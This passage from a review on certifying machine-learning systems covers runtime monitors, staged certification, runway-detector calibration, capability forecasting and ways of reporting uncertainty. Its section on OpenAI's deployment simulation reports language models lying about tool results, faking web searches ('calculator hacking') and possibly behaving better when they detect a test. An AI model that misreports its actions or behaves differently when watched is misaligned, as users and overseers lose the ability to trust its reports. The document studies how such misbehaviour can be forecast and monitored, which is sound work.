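In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of monitor and build one of each for a network that finds runways in camera images. The first checks the stated conditions, such as the aircraft's distance and angle from the runway. The second flags images whose simple properties, such as brightness, are unusual compared with the training images. The third checks the network's internal values for signs that its answer is wrong. None of the three can replace the others, because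 a network can fail on a familiar image and succeed on an unusual one.

Even a monitor that checks only the stated operating conditions is hard to build. Those conditions included clear daylight without fog or rain, but the data contained no weather records, so the monitor could check only the aircraft's position and attitude. Only 64% of the 12,212 training images passed this partial check.

Dario and colleagues score a monitor on how many dangerous images it accepts and how many safe ones it rejects. Both figures belong in the manufacturer's claim. Suppose the shuttle has approval for dry roads only, at a site where half the planned runs are wet. Its monitor cancels 2% of dry runs by mistake and lets 5% of wet ones through. Of 1,000 planned runs, 490 dry and 25 wet ones go ahead. About 0.11% of these end in contact, although the chance on the certified dry curve is practically zero. Nearly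 all the risk comes from the wet runs that the monitor wrongly allowed.

That calculation assumes the monitor misses wet runs at random. If it missed the slipperiest 5% instead, perhaps because a thin film of water looks dry, about 1.4% of the runs that went ahead would end in contact. With no monitor the rate would be 1.1%, though over nearly twice as many runs. A certifier should therefore test the shuttle and its monitor together.

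Misidentifying conditions also distorts the evidence. Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled some of their clear-day results as other conditions, which inflated the estimates most for conditions with few genuine cases. For the detector that found five of 22 people in fog, adding 22 mislabelled clear-day cases would raise the apparent detection rate from 23% to about 44%.

Some monitors come with a statistical guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one that accumulates evidence against a safety certificate as the system runs. It limits the probability of a false alarm however often the operator checks, and its designers can raise that limit to get earlier detection. The guarantee does not cover missed alarms, which matter more for safety.

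A system can also change its behaviour when it detects a problem. Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues (2026), in *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems*, simulated a ship that recalculates its risks and avoids the most dangerous situations. It met its safety requirements in 14 of 20 disturbed scenarios, while a fixed controller met them in none. But the requirements were very lenient. One allowed up to a 95% chance of a near-collision within the next 50 situations. Vázquez and colleagues also warn that a system may be unable to detect that it has left its stated conditions.

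### Widening the permitted conditions in stages

Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, propose that a certificate should list permitted pairs of use and context, and that regulators should revise the list as evidence accumulates. They compare this with drug approval, where a regulator first allows limited uses under close supervision. Testing has three stages:

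1. Early-phase testing uses models and controlled settings to find faults while the design is still cheap to change.
2. Transitional testing puts the system in real environments under close control, and deliberately seeks out hard cases.
3. Confirmatory testing allows normal use within the permitted pairs, with monitoring that regulators gradually reduce.

A system can move back a stage as well as forward. One example is a delivery drone that must land at once if it loses its wireless connection, and might land on a delivery robot. The drone seldom loses the signal in a suburb, but concrete buildings block it more often in a city, so the same drone needs a separate assessment there. The designer could also change the drone so that it lands only on certain roofs, where there are no robots.

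For the shuttle, a certifier could first permit only dry roads, then have the manufacturer make supervised wet stops against foam obstacles. If seven of 300 stops ended in contact, the upper limit on the wet contact rate would be 4.3%, low enough to permit wet roads under a 5% rule. The certifier would have to fix the number of stops beforehand or use a method that allows repeated checks.

More dry runs can't replace these stops, so the manufacturer has to pay for tests outside the conditions in which the shuttle earns money.

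## How well have developers' predictions held up?

The guarantees in the last few sections depend on assumptions that may fail in use, so a certifier will want to know how developers' past predictions compared with what their systems did. Few such comparisons exist. Three well-documented ones cover chatbots after release, cameras that locate a runway, and language models answering test questions.

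### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In June 2026, OpenAI described deployment simulation, a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues explain how it works in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cuts each one off after a user's message.
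2. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. A grading model checks each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, fabricated facts or lying about what a tool returned. The share of replies showing each kind is the forecast.
4. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies, and the developer compares the two shares.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts don't cover them.

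Models seldom recognise replayed conversations as tests, which is an advantage over most safety tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of the real ones and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests, compared with 99% to 100% for conventional test suites. A model that behaves better when it detects a test would therefore have little opportunity to do so in replayed conversations.

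### Good on direction, no better on rates

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in seven (54%).

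Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods gave different results in only five of them. Three of those five concerned extremist content, where the challenging prompts produced no unsafe answers from any model and so could not predict a change in either direction. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the challenging prompts were right 16 times.

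Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The table gives some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

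In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, so the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the correlation between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale was 0.91 across 60 forecasts for three releases. Some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well with the outcome. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. The paper gives a median error of a factor of 1.5 for the simulation, and the assumption of no change does about as well for GPT-5.4.

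The formal test gave the same result. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would get a better average logarithmic score than the previous model's rates, and the data did not support it. They point out that the simulation did better in categories where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, coming closer than the previous model's rate in eight of 11. But a developer can't know before release which rates will change, and can only pick out the categories where the forecast differs from the old rate by that much. GPT-5.4 had eight such categories, and the simulation was closer in four.

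### When the forecasts were fixed

The dates of the forecasts matter for the same reason that a manufacturer should deposit its claim before testing. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before they first looked at the real rates. They later corrected an error in the estimates from the challenging prompts and a wrongly copied rate for GPT-5.2.

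| Forecasts | Closer than the previous model's rates | Closer than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| 20 April, before seeing the outcomes | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| Corrected after seeing the outcomes | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Here *p* is the chance of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. Only the forecasts of 6 March would satisfy a certifier who wanted the claim made before the system went into use. Those forecasts show no clear advantage over either alternative. Williams and colleagues disclose this history and say that the last comparison with challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

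One registered forecast, that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about one reply in 35,000, did come true. The audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour at that rate would typically occur 20 times in such a sample. However, the forecast depends on the audit detecting anything that occurs at least ten times, and only one case supports this assumption. When the researchers went back to the release of GPT-5.1, the audit of simulated replies found calculator hacking, which was new at the time.

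### Where the 21-fold error came from

A forecast can fail because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the real service. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. The ratio of forecast to real rate is then a product:

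forecast / real rate = (forecast / second simulation) × (second simulation / real rate)

The first factor measures the change in conversations, since the model and the simulation are the same in both runs. The second measures the simulation's faults, since the model and the conversations are the same. The two factors can partly cancel each other.

Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the simulation must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the kind that serves ChatGPT's users, which they have since changed. The software mismatch would also help explain why the direction forecasts were better, because these compare one simulated rate with another,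 and a fault that affects both models equally does not affect the comparison.

A developer can look for such faults before release by rerunning the current model on its own past conversations and comparing the new replies with the ones it actually gave. A certifier could reasonably ask for this check with every forecast, though it wouldn't catch a fault that affects only the new model.

Simulation is harder for agents, whose next step depends on files, web pages and other tools that change constantly. Letting an unreleased agent act on the real ones could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. At first, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. The share rose to 49.5%, close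 to chance, once the model simulating the tools had a copy of the code, records of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. This shows that the simulated sessions look real. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting, but no later outcomes to compare them with.

### Rates without intervals

OpenAI's forecasts are single rates. The error bars in the charts show only one standard error from sampling, which is the uncertainty that comes from grading a limited number of replies.

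Sampling error explains little of the gap between the predicted and real rates. If the simulation covered about 200,000 replies, roughly the size of the GPT-5.2 sample, then the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 represents three or four cases of calculator hacking. The 95% interval for a count that small extends to about 5 per 100,000, far below the real rate of 35. The same rough calculation for all 20 behaviours, allowing for sampling error in the real rates too, puts nine of them outside their 95% intervals. Sampling error alone would put about one outside.

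A certifier can therefore test the rates, and would reject many of them, but can't test whether OpenAI knew how uncertain the rates were. The published figure of 1.7 could have meant "1.7, and very probably below 5", which would have been badly wrong, or "1.7, but possibly 40, because the browser in the simulation may not behave like the real one", which would have been useful.

OpenAI could base intervals for new forecasts on its past errors. Its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 provide 40 of these, and conformal prediction would take the second-largest as a 95% limit on the next error. This assumes that the new error is exchangeable with the 40, but forecasts for the same release share the same software and can all be wrong together. It would be safer to count each release as one test and record only its worst error. The largest error across 19 releases would then give a 95% limit for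 the twentieth, but 19 releases is too many to wait for, so for now any interval would have to rest partly on judgement.

The claim would also need dates. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical behaviour varied more while one model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of that variation may come from OpenAI changing the instructions it gives the model, and each such change would create a new version of the system.

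### Forecasts from old public chats

Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to release. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with private data for 19 behaviours.

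The forecasts were rough but informative. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

WildChat was much less useful for predicting behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, such as promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these behaviours as for the rest, as one might expect, since the conversations are short and were recorded before people used chatbots much for such tasks. Outsiders also can't usually read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge whether the model meant to mislead. Withholding this reasoning raised the average error for misaligned behaviours from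 a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

An auditor with only public data could therefore detect an error by a factor of 20 in a developer's forecast for ordinary conversation, but not an error by a factor of two. For agents, the public data are too weak to detect even an error by a factor of 20.

### A distribution for each corner of the runway

Camera-based landing systems for aircraft make a forecast of the aircraft's position from every image, and the developer can check each forecast against a measured position. The software first finds known points in the image, such as the four corners of the runway, and then calculates where the aircraft must be for those points to appear where they do.

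The network built by Valentin and colleagues at Stanford and Airbus outputs a normal distribution for each coordinate of each corner. They trained it on 10,093 images from a public collection of runway pictures and tested it on 1,261 others. The version whose calibration they studied was wrong by 0.8 pixels on average, and it typically predicted a standard deviation of about one pixel.

The predicted distributions were slightly too narrow, and Valentin and colleagues suggest widening them by about 20% for safety-critical use. If the true spread is 20% larger than stated, a 95% interval contains about 90% of outcomes. But a limit at 5.33 standard deviations, which satellite navigation uses for a risk of one in ten million, would fail about 90 times as often as allowed. A test on 1,261 images is also too small to show whether errors follow a normal curve that far out.

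They also adapted a consistency check from satellite navigation. The system calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from the network's estimates of all four corners, then works out where the corners should appear. It measures how far the estimates are from those places, in units of the stated standard deviations, and rejects the whole set if the disagreement is too large. The check can detect a disagreement because the four corners supply eight coordinates, two more than the six needed for position and orientation.

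The check depends on calibration. If the operator sets it to reject 1% of good images, but every stated standard deviation should be 20% larger, it will reject about 4% of them.

Valentin and colleagues tested the check by shifting the far end of the runway by 184 m, which imitates a common mistake of the network. The check clearly separated these cases from normal ones, but the test included no other kind of fault. The check can't detect an error that moves all the corners to where they would appear from a different aircraft position. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to validate the system on real-world images.

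### Adding distributions to an existing detector

Klushyn and colleagues, most of them at Airbus, came closer to real conditions. They trained an additional part to output a distribution around each point that an existing runway detector finds. They left the detector unchanged because retraining it could change its answers, and the manufacturer might then have to validate or certify it again.

Their data consist of more than a million images from cameras on real aircraft, taken from about 6 km out until touchdown, by day and night and at dawn and dusk. On photographs of people, the stated and observed coverage of their normal distributions had differed by about 6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.2 points for a heavier-tailed version. The normal version did much better on runways, with a coverage curve close to the ideal line. Klushyn and colleagues attribute this to the simpler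 subject, since a runway has a fixed shape and is seldom obscured.

That result has three limits. First, the calibration checks count only runways the detector found, because a missed runway has no corner errors to measure. This is like testing the shuttle's stopping gaps but leaving out the runs in which it never braked. A certifier would need a separate figure for missed runways.

Good calibration in the image also did not carry over fully to the aircraft's position, which the rest of the navigation system uses. Klushyn and colleagues found this by comparing the calculated positions with precise satellite measurements. They attribute it to a straight-line approximation, which breaks down when the runway is far away and only a few pixels wide, and to the assumption that the camera's lens and mounting are known exactly. Errors in those add uncertainty that the stated distribution leaves out.

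The third limit is the weather. Klushyn and colleagues tested the system on a foggy approach to Charlotte Douglas International Airport, which was unlike its training data. The system failed on several images, and its distributions did not consistently widen when it did. They conclude that distributions learned from familiar images don't capture epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar ones. A navigation system that relied on those distributions would give too much weight to the camera-based estimates when they were wrong.

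Neither study reports calibration in rain or snow, or a landing guided by the camera system. The number of images also overstates the evidence, since successive images from one approach are very similar. The number of separate approaches matters more for a claim about new airports or new weather, but Klushyn and colleagues don't give it.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

ADeLe is a method for predicting whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly. It develops the idea of predictable success that the six imaginary cars illustrate. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues describe the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), a preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2026.

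A language model rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 upwards, for how much it requires abilities such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science or understanding other people's beliefs. A 19th rating measures how hard the answer is to guess. Researchers can then run a model on thousands of rated questions to find its ability on each scale, defined as the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has an ability of 2 on some scale and a question requires 4, the model will probably fail, whatever its other strengths. To make forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model, which turns the 19 ratings into a probability of success.

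They tested this on 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The table shows discrimination and calibration error for ADeLe and for a language model trained to forecast directly from the question text, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. Discrimination is the chance that a question the model gets right had a higher forecast than one it gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration error is the average gap between the forecast probabilities and the observed success rates.

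| Questions | ADeLe: discrimination | ADeLe: calibration error | Trained on text: discrimination | Trained on text: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1.1 points | 0.84 | 4.3 points |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 2.2 points | 0.79 | 7.5 points |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 3.7 points | 0.69 | 12.1 points |

ADeLe's advantage grows as questions become less familiar, which is when users most need a forecast. A third method, based on simple word statistics for each question, matched the others fairly closely on familiar tasks but fell to 0.48 on new benchmarks, slightly worse than guessing.

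The results for OpenAI's o1 show why a certifier needs to measure both calibration and discrimination. On new benchmarks, the calibration error for o1 was only 1.5 points, but discrimination fell to 0.71, from 0.85 on familiar tasks. The forecasts were right on average but much less useful for deciding which questions to withhold from the model. For GPT-4o, discrimination was higher, at 0.83, but so was the calibration error, at 5.8 points.

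Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to gaps in their data. Some benchmarks combine demands that rarely occur together in the others, so leaving one out removes nearly all the examples of that combination. There were also too few very hard questions to show where the best models fail. This shortage has probably worsened, because current models are far ahead of o1, the strongest model in the preprint. The benchmarks also include few of the long, interactive tasks that agents carry out.

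*ADeLe*, an article by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, describes the method as about 88% accurate at predicting performance on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The preprint reports discrimination scores for those two models of 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks. If the 88% comes from the familiar-task scores, it doesn't apply to new tasks and isn't the share of forecasts that came true. Accuracy would be a poor measure here because someone who forecast success for o1 on every question would be right 84% of the time.

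### Who checked, and on what

| | Deployment simulation | Runway cameras | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | How often each of 20 behaviours will occur | Where each runway corner is in an image | Whether a model will answer a question correctly |
| Form | A single rate | A normal distribution | A probability |
| Who checked it | OpenAI, with its own grading model | The systems' developers | The method's developers, on other organisations' models |
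| Outcomes used | Real use after release | Images kept back from training | Questions kept back from training |
| Main source of large errors | A simulation unlike the real service | Fog, and the step from image to position | Combinations of demands missing from the data |

ADeLe's probabilities need no interval, because a probability is already a complete predictive distribution for a yes-or-no outcome. Each runway distribution is also complete, but it covers only one corner in one image. OpenAI's forecasts are the least complete, but their test was the hardest because the outcomes came from people using the product after release. Testing on images or questions held out from the same collection is easier, as the fall in ADeLe's scores on new benchmarks suggests.

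No certifier chose the cases in any of the three studies. In OpenAI's study, the same grading model measured both the forecast and the outcome, so the two rates would agree even if it consistently missed a behaviour. An outside auditor could have people grade a sample of the replies, if OpenAI shared them. The work of Valentin and colleagues, whose runway images are public, would be easier to repeat than that of Klushyn and colleagues, whose images are company property.

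More data of the same kind would have done little to reduce the largest errors. Ten times as many simulated replies would have given a more precise estimate of the wrong rate of calculator hacking, and another million images in clear weather would not have prepared the runway detector for fog. A certifier should therefore ask each developer to forecast one case that differs from its data in a known way, such as an airport, a benchmark or a group of users that it left out. The developer should also state beforehand how much worse it expects that forecast to be.

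## How should the two kinds of uncertainty be reported?

A developer can report the two kinds of uncertainty in a forecast as one combined figure or separately. Suppose two shuttle makers each report a 2.5% chance of contact on a wet stop. The first shuttle's gap averaged 1.96 m over 5,000 wet stops, and the second's averaged 2.00 m over only 25. For both shuttles, the gap varies from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 1 m.

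If the barely tested shuttle's true average were 2 m, its contact rate would be 2.3%. But its measured average comes from only 25 stops, so it has a standard error of 0.2 m. Averaging the contact rate over the plausible true values gives 2.5%. Anyone predicting contact at the next wet stop should use 2.5% for both shuttles.

The two shuttles still call for different responses. Suppose a site owner allows contact on at most 2% of wet stops. The well-tested shuttle's rate is almost certainly between 2.3% and 2.7%, so more tests won't help. Its maker has to make it brake earlier, or the owner has to keep it in the depot when it rains. If the 25 stops are the only evidence, the barely tested shuttle has about a 39% chance of already meeting the limit, and a few hundred more wet stops would probably show whether it does.

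### Confidence in a frequency

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. Asked for the probability that the next toss of a coin gives heads, a person answers with one number. Asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, the same person has to answer with a curve that shows how probable each share is. If *p*(*φ*) is the height of that curve at frequency *φ*, then

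probability of heads on the next toss = ∫ *φ* *p*(*φ*) d*φ*

The single number can therefore be calculated from the curve, but it does not contain enough information to reconstruct the curve. In Kaplan and Garrick's "probability of frequency" format, an analyst reports a frequency together with their confidence in it. For example, they might be 90% confident that damage of a given size happens no more often than a stated rate.

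The barely tested shuttle's true average gap has a 90% probability of being above 1.74 m, which is 1.28 standard errors below 2 m. An average of 1.74 m would give a contact rate of 4.1%.

| Statement about wet stops | Barely tested (25 stops) | Well tested (5,000 stops) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% confident that the contact rate is at most | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 50% confident that it is at most | 2.3% | 2.5% |
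| 90% confident that it is at most | 4.1% | 2.6% |
| Merged chance of contact | 2.5% | 2.5% |

These figures assume a normal distribution with a known standard deviation. They come only from counted test stops, so they don't rely on a network's own split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Confidence here means a degree of belief, whereas in a tolerance bound it means the success rate over repeated test programmes. In this simple case, both give the same numbers.

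A full report would repeat the calculation for every gap, producing a family of curves like the one the EPA required for the waste repository. For instance, the maker of the barely tested shuttle could be 90% confident that at most 1.2% of wet stops overrun the obstacle by half a metre or more.

Kaplan and Garrick also add an "other" category for failures that nobody has thought of. None has happened in the 25 stops so far, but with 95% confidence that rules out only rates above 11%. The 4.1% therefore covers ordinary braking, not every way the shuttle could hit something.

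### "90% sure" and "a 90% chance"

Ordinary English already has different wording for ignorance and chance. Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, predicted that people say they are "90% sure" about things they regard as knowable and speak of "a 90% chance" for outcomes they regard as random. In 965 statements collected from two years of the *New York Times*, speakers used words such as "chance" and "likely" for 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, but for only 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source.

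Listeners draw the same distinction. In one study, students read pairs of statements, such as one from a person who was 70% sure of winning a poker tournament and one from a person who saw a 70% chance of winning. They then matched ten possible reasons to the speakers. The 105 students in the main analysis made the predicted match for an average of 7.8 of the ten reasons, compared with the five expected from guessing.

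In another study, 299 students estimated how likely it was that a friend had worn a cap the day before. They knew how often he wore one and had a vague or firmer impression of having seen it. Students asked how "sure" they were gave more weight to the impression, and those asked for the "chance" gave more weight to his habits. The wording had no significant effect on the average estimate, and the shifts in weight explained only about 3% to 4% of the variation.

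A maker who wrote "we are 97.5% sure that the shuttle will stop in time" could therefore seem to know something about that particular stop. "We are 90% sure that the chance of contact is below 4.1%" uses "sure" and "chance" where readers expect them. However, none of the studies tested a sentence that combines the two, and most participants were American students.

### Ranges, caveats and trust

A manufacturer may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust it less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments, with 4,249 people, that tested this. In the first, 1,122 people read a statistic, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the true figure could be somewhat higher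 or lower.

On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 when no uncertainty was reported, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal caveat. Across all four experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and the caveat lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number. In another experiment, with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate did not significantly reduce trust in the number or in the people who produced it.

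Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues found a similar pattern among 10,519 people in 12 countries who read about COVID-19 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They advise communicators to give a range where possible and to avoid vague statements that a figure is uncertain.

People may accept a range without taking in how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the uncertainty they described around a number, readers' ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. In a UK study of 2,309 people by Kerr and colleagues, participants who read a forecast of 591 deaths a day with a range of 371 to 1,081 rated it as no more uncertain than those who saw 591 alone.

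Readers might therefore get the same impression from a range of 0.8% to 5.5% for the barely tested shuttle as from 2.3% to 2.7% for the well-tested one. The maker should also explain what the width of the range means for the decision, for example that the tests have not yet shown whether the barely tested shuttle meets the 2% limit.

### What each reader can do with the figure

The way uncertainty is reported can change how much people trust an AI without improving their decisions. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) cites a study in which stating an AI model's confidence as a frequency helped users calibrate their trust but did not make their decisions more accurate. In another study it cites, stating any accuracy made people rely on the AI more, even when the figure was 50% on a yes-or-no task, which is no better than a coin toss. According to *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI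 Collaboration* (2026), hedged answers made users accept an AI's advice less often without making them more accurate.

Labelling the kind of uncertainty can also change how much people rely on an AI. Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, had 240 people predict health insurance costs with an AI's help. People relied on the AI less when it reported either kind of uncertainty, and the drop was larger for randomness in the data than for gaps in the model's knowledge. For a single prediction with a given total uncertainty, the label should make no difference, so reacting to it could lead to worse decisions.

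Bystanders have only seconds to act on what they see. In *Uncertainty on Display*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people to cross a virtual street at night in front of a driverless car. In some trials, the car braked steadily while a screen on it showed "Pedestrian Detected" with a confidence of 90% or 20%. In others, it slowed, sped up again and then stopped, gently to express high confidence and more abruptly to express low confidence. Participants found the percentages clearer and felt safer with them. But the car always stopped and the percentages were invented, so the experiment couldn't show whether the display would keep people from stepping in front of a car that wasn't going to stop.

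A manufacturer should therefore give each reader the part of the claim relevant to the choices that reader can make. For the barely tested shuttle, it could make the following statements.

| Reader | Choice | Useful statement |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Approve, restrict or order more tests | From 25 wet stops, 90% confidence that at most 4.1% of wet stops end in contact. If 75 more stops gave the same average, this would fall to 3.1%. |
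| Operator | Run the shuttle today or not | On a wet road, about one stop in 40 would end in contact. |
| Passenger or bystander | Board, cross or keep clear | Whether the shuttle has approval for today's weather, and where it is safe to stand |

Rabanser and colleagues consider it an open question which statements of uncertainty non-experts can act on. They suggest testing whether measured reliability figures calibrate users' trust better than an agent's own statements of confidence. A certifier could ask for a similar test of any notice meant for passengers.

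### A commander who must judge before launch

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human action, so a commander has to make the legal judgement in advance. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks that are likely to cause excessive civilian harm compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must judge this reasonably from the information available to them, but they don't have to be certain.

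In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that circles over an area and dives onto armoured vehicles. In tests, it identifies these with 99% accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Trumbull suggests launching it at night, when children are unlikely to be on a bus, and keeping it at least 500 feet from schools, where buses usually park.

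The rate of one in ten has no stated confidence. If the testers showed the drone ten buses and it misidentified one, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 39%. If it misidentified 100 out of 1,000, the limit is about 12%. The commander also needs to know how many buses are in the area, because at one in ten a drone that detects 20 buses would attack two on average. If the testers flew only by day, the rate may be different at night. Trumbull's precaution would still help whatever the rate, because striking an empty bus does much less harm.

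Whether an uncertainty is reducible also affects what a military should do after an accident. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines drones that kill civilians because the software misreads a local clothing pattern seen from a certain angle. Thorough testing had missed the fault, so Kwik accepts that the first deaths may be a genuine accident. But Kwik argues that once field reports make the fault knowable, the military should take all feasible steps to prevent a recurrence. Kwik presents the proposed procedure as best practice, not a binding legal duty. A commander who received only an updated overall error rate would not learn which clothing or region to watch for.

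Sometimes nobody can justify a number for the epistemic uncertainty. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues therefore propose assessing the strength of the background knowledge as well as the likelihood and severity of harm. Their criteria include the relevance of the data, the validity of the assumptions and the degree of agreement among experts. A shuttle certifier could similarly grade the strength of knowledge about the "other" failures, since 25 stops provide little evidence about them.

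### Is one merged figure enough?

For a single decision, one figure that combines both kinds of uncertainty is enough. An operator deciding whether to risk one wet stop faces the same 2.5% chance of contact whichever shuttle makes it. If every contact does the same harm, the expected harm over any number of stops is also the same for both shuttles.

However, because the barely tested shuttle's stops all share one uncertain average, it has about a 2% chance of eight or more contacts in 100 wet stops, compared with 0.4% for the well-tested one. Kaplan and Garrick allow analysts to reduce a family of curves to one number when comparing designs, but warn that this loses a lot of information.

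A certifier also has to decide what the maker should test next, and the merged figure is a poor guide. If the barely tested shuttle's maker made 75 more wet stops and the average stayed at 2 m, the merged figure would fall only from 2.5% to 2.3%, so a maker judged on it would have little reason to pay for the tests. The 90% figure would fall from 4.1% to 3.1%, so setting the limit on that figure would reward the extra testing. The well-tested shuttle's maker could gain almost nothing from more tests under either rule, and would have to improve the brakes.
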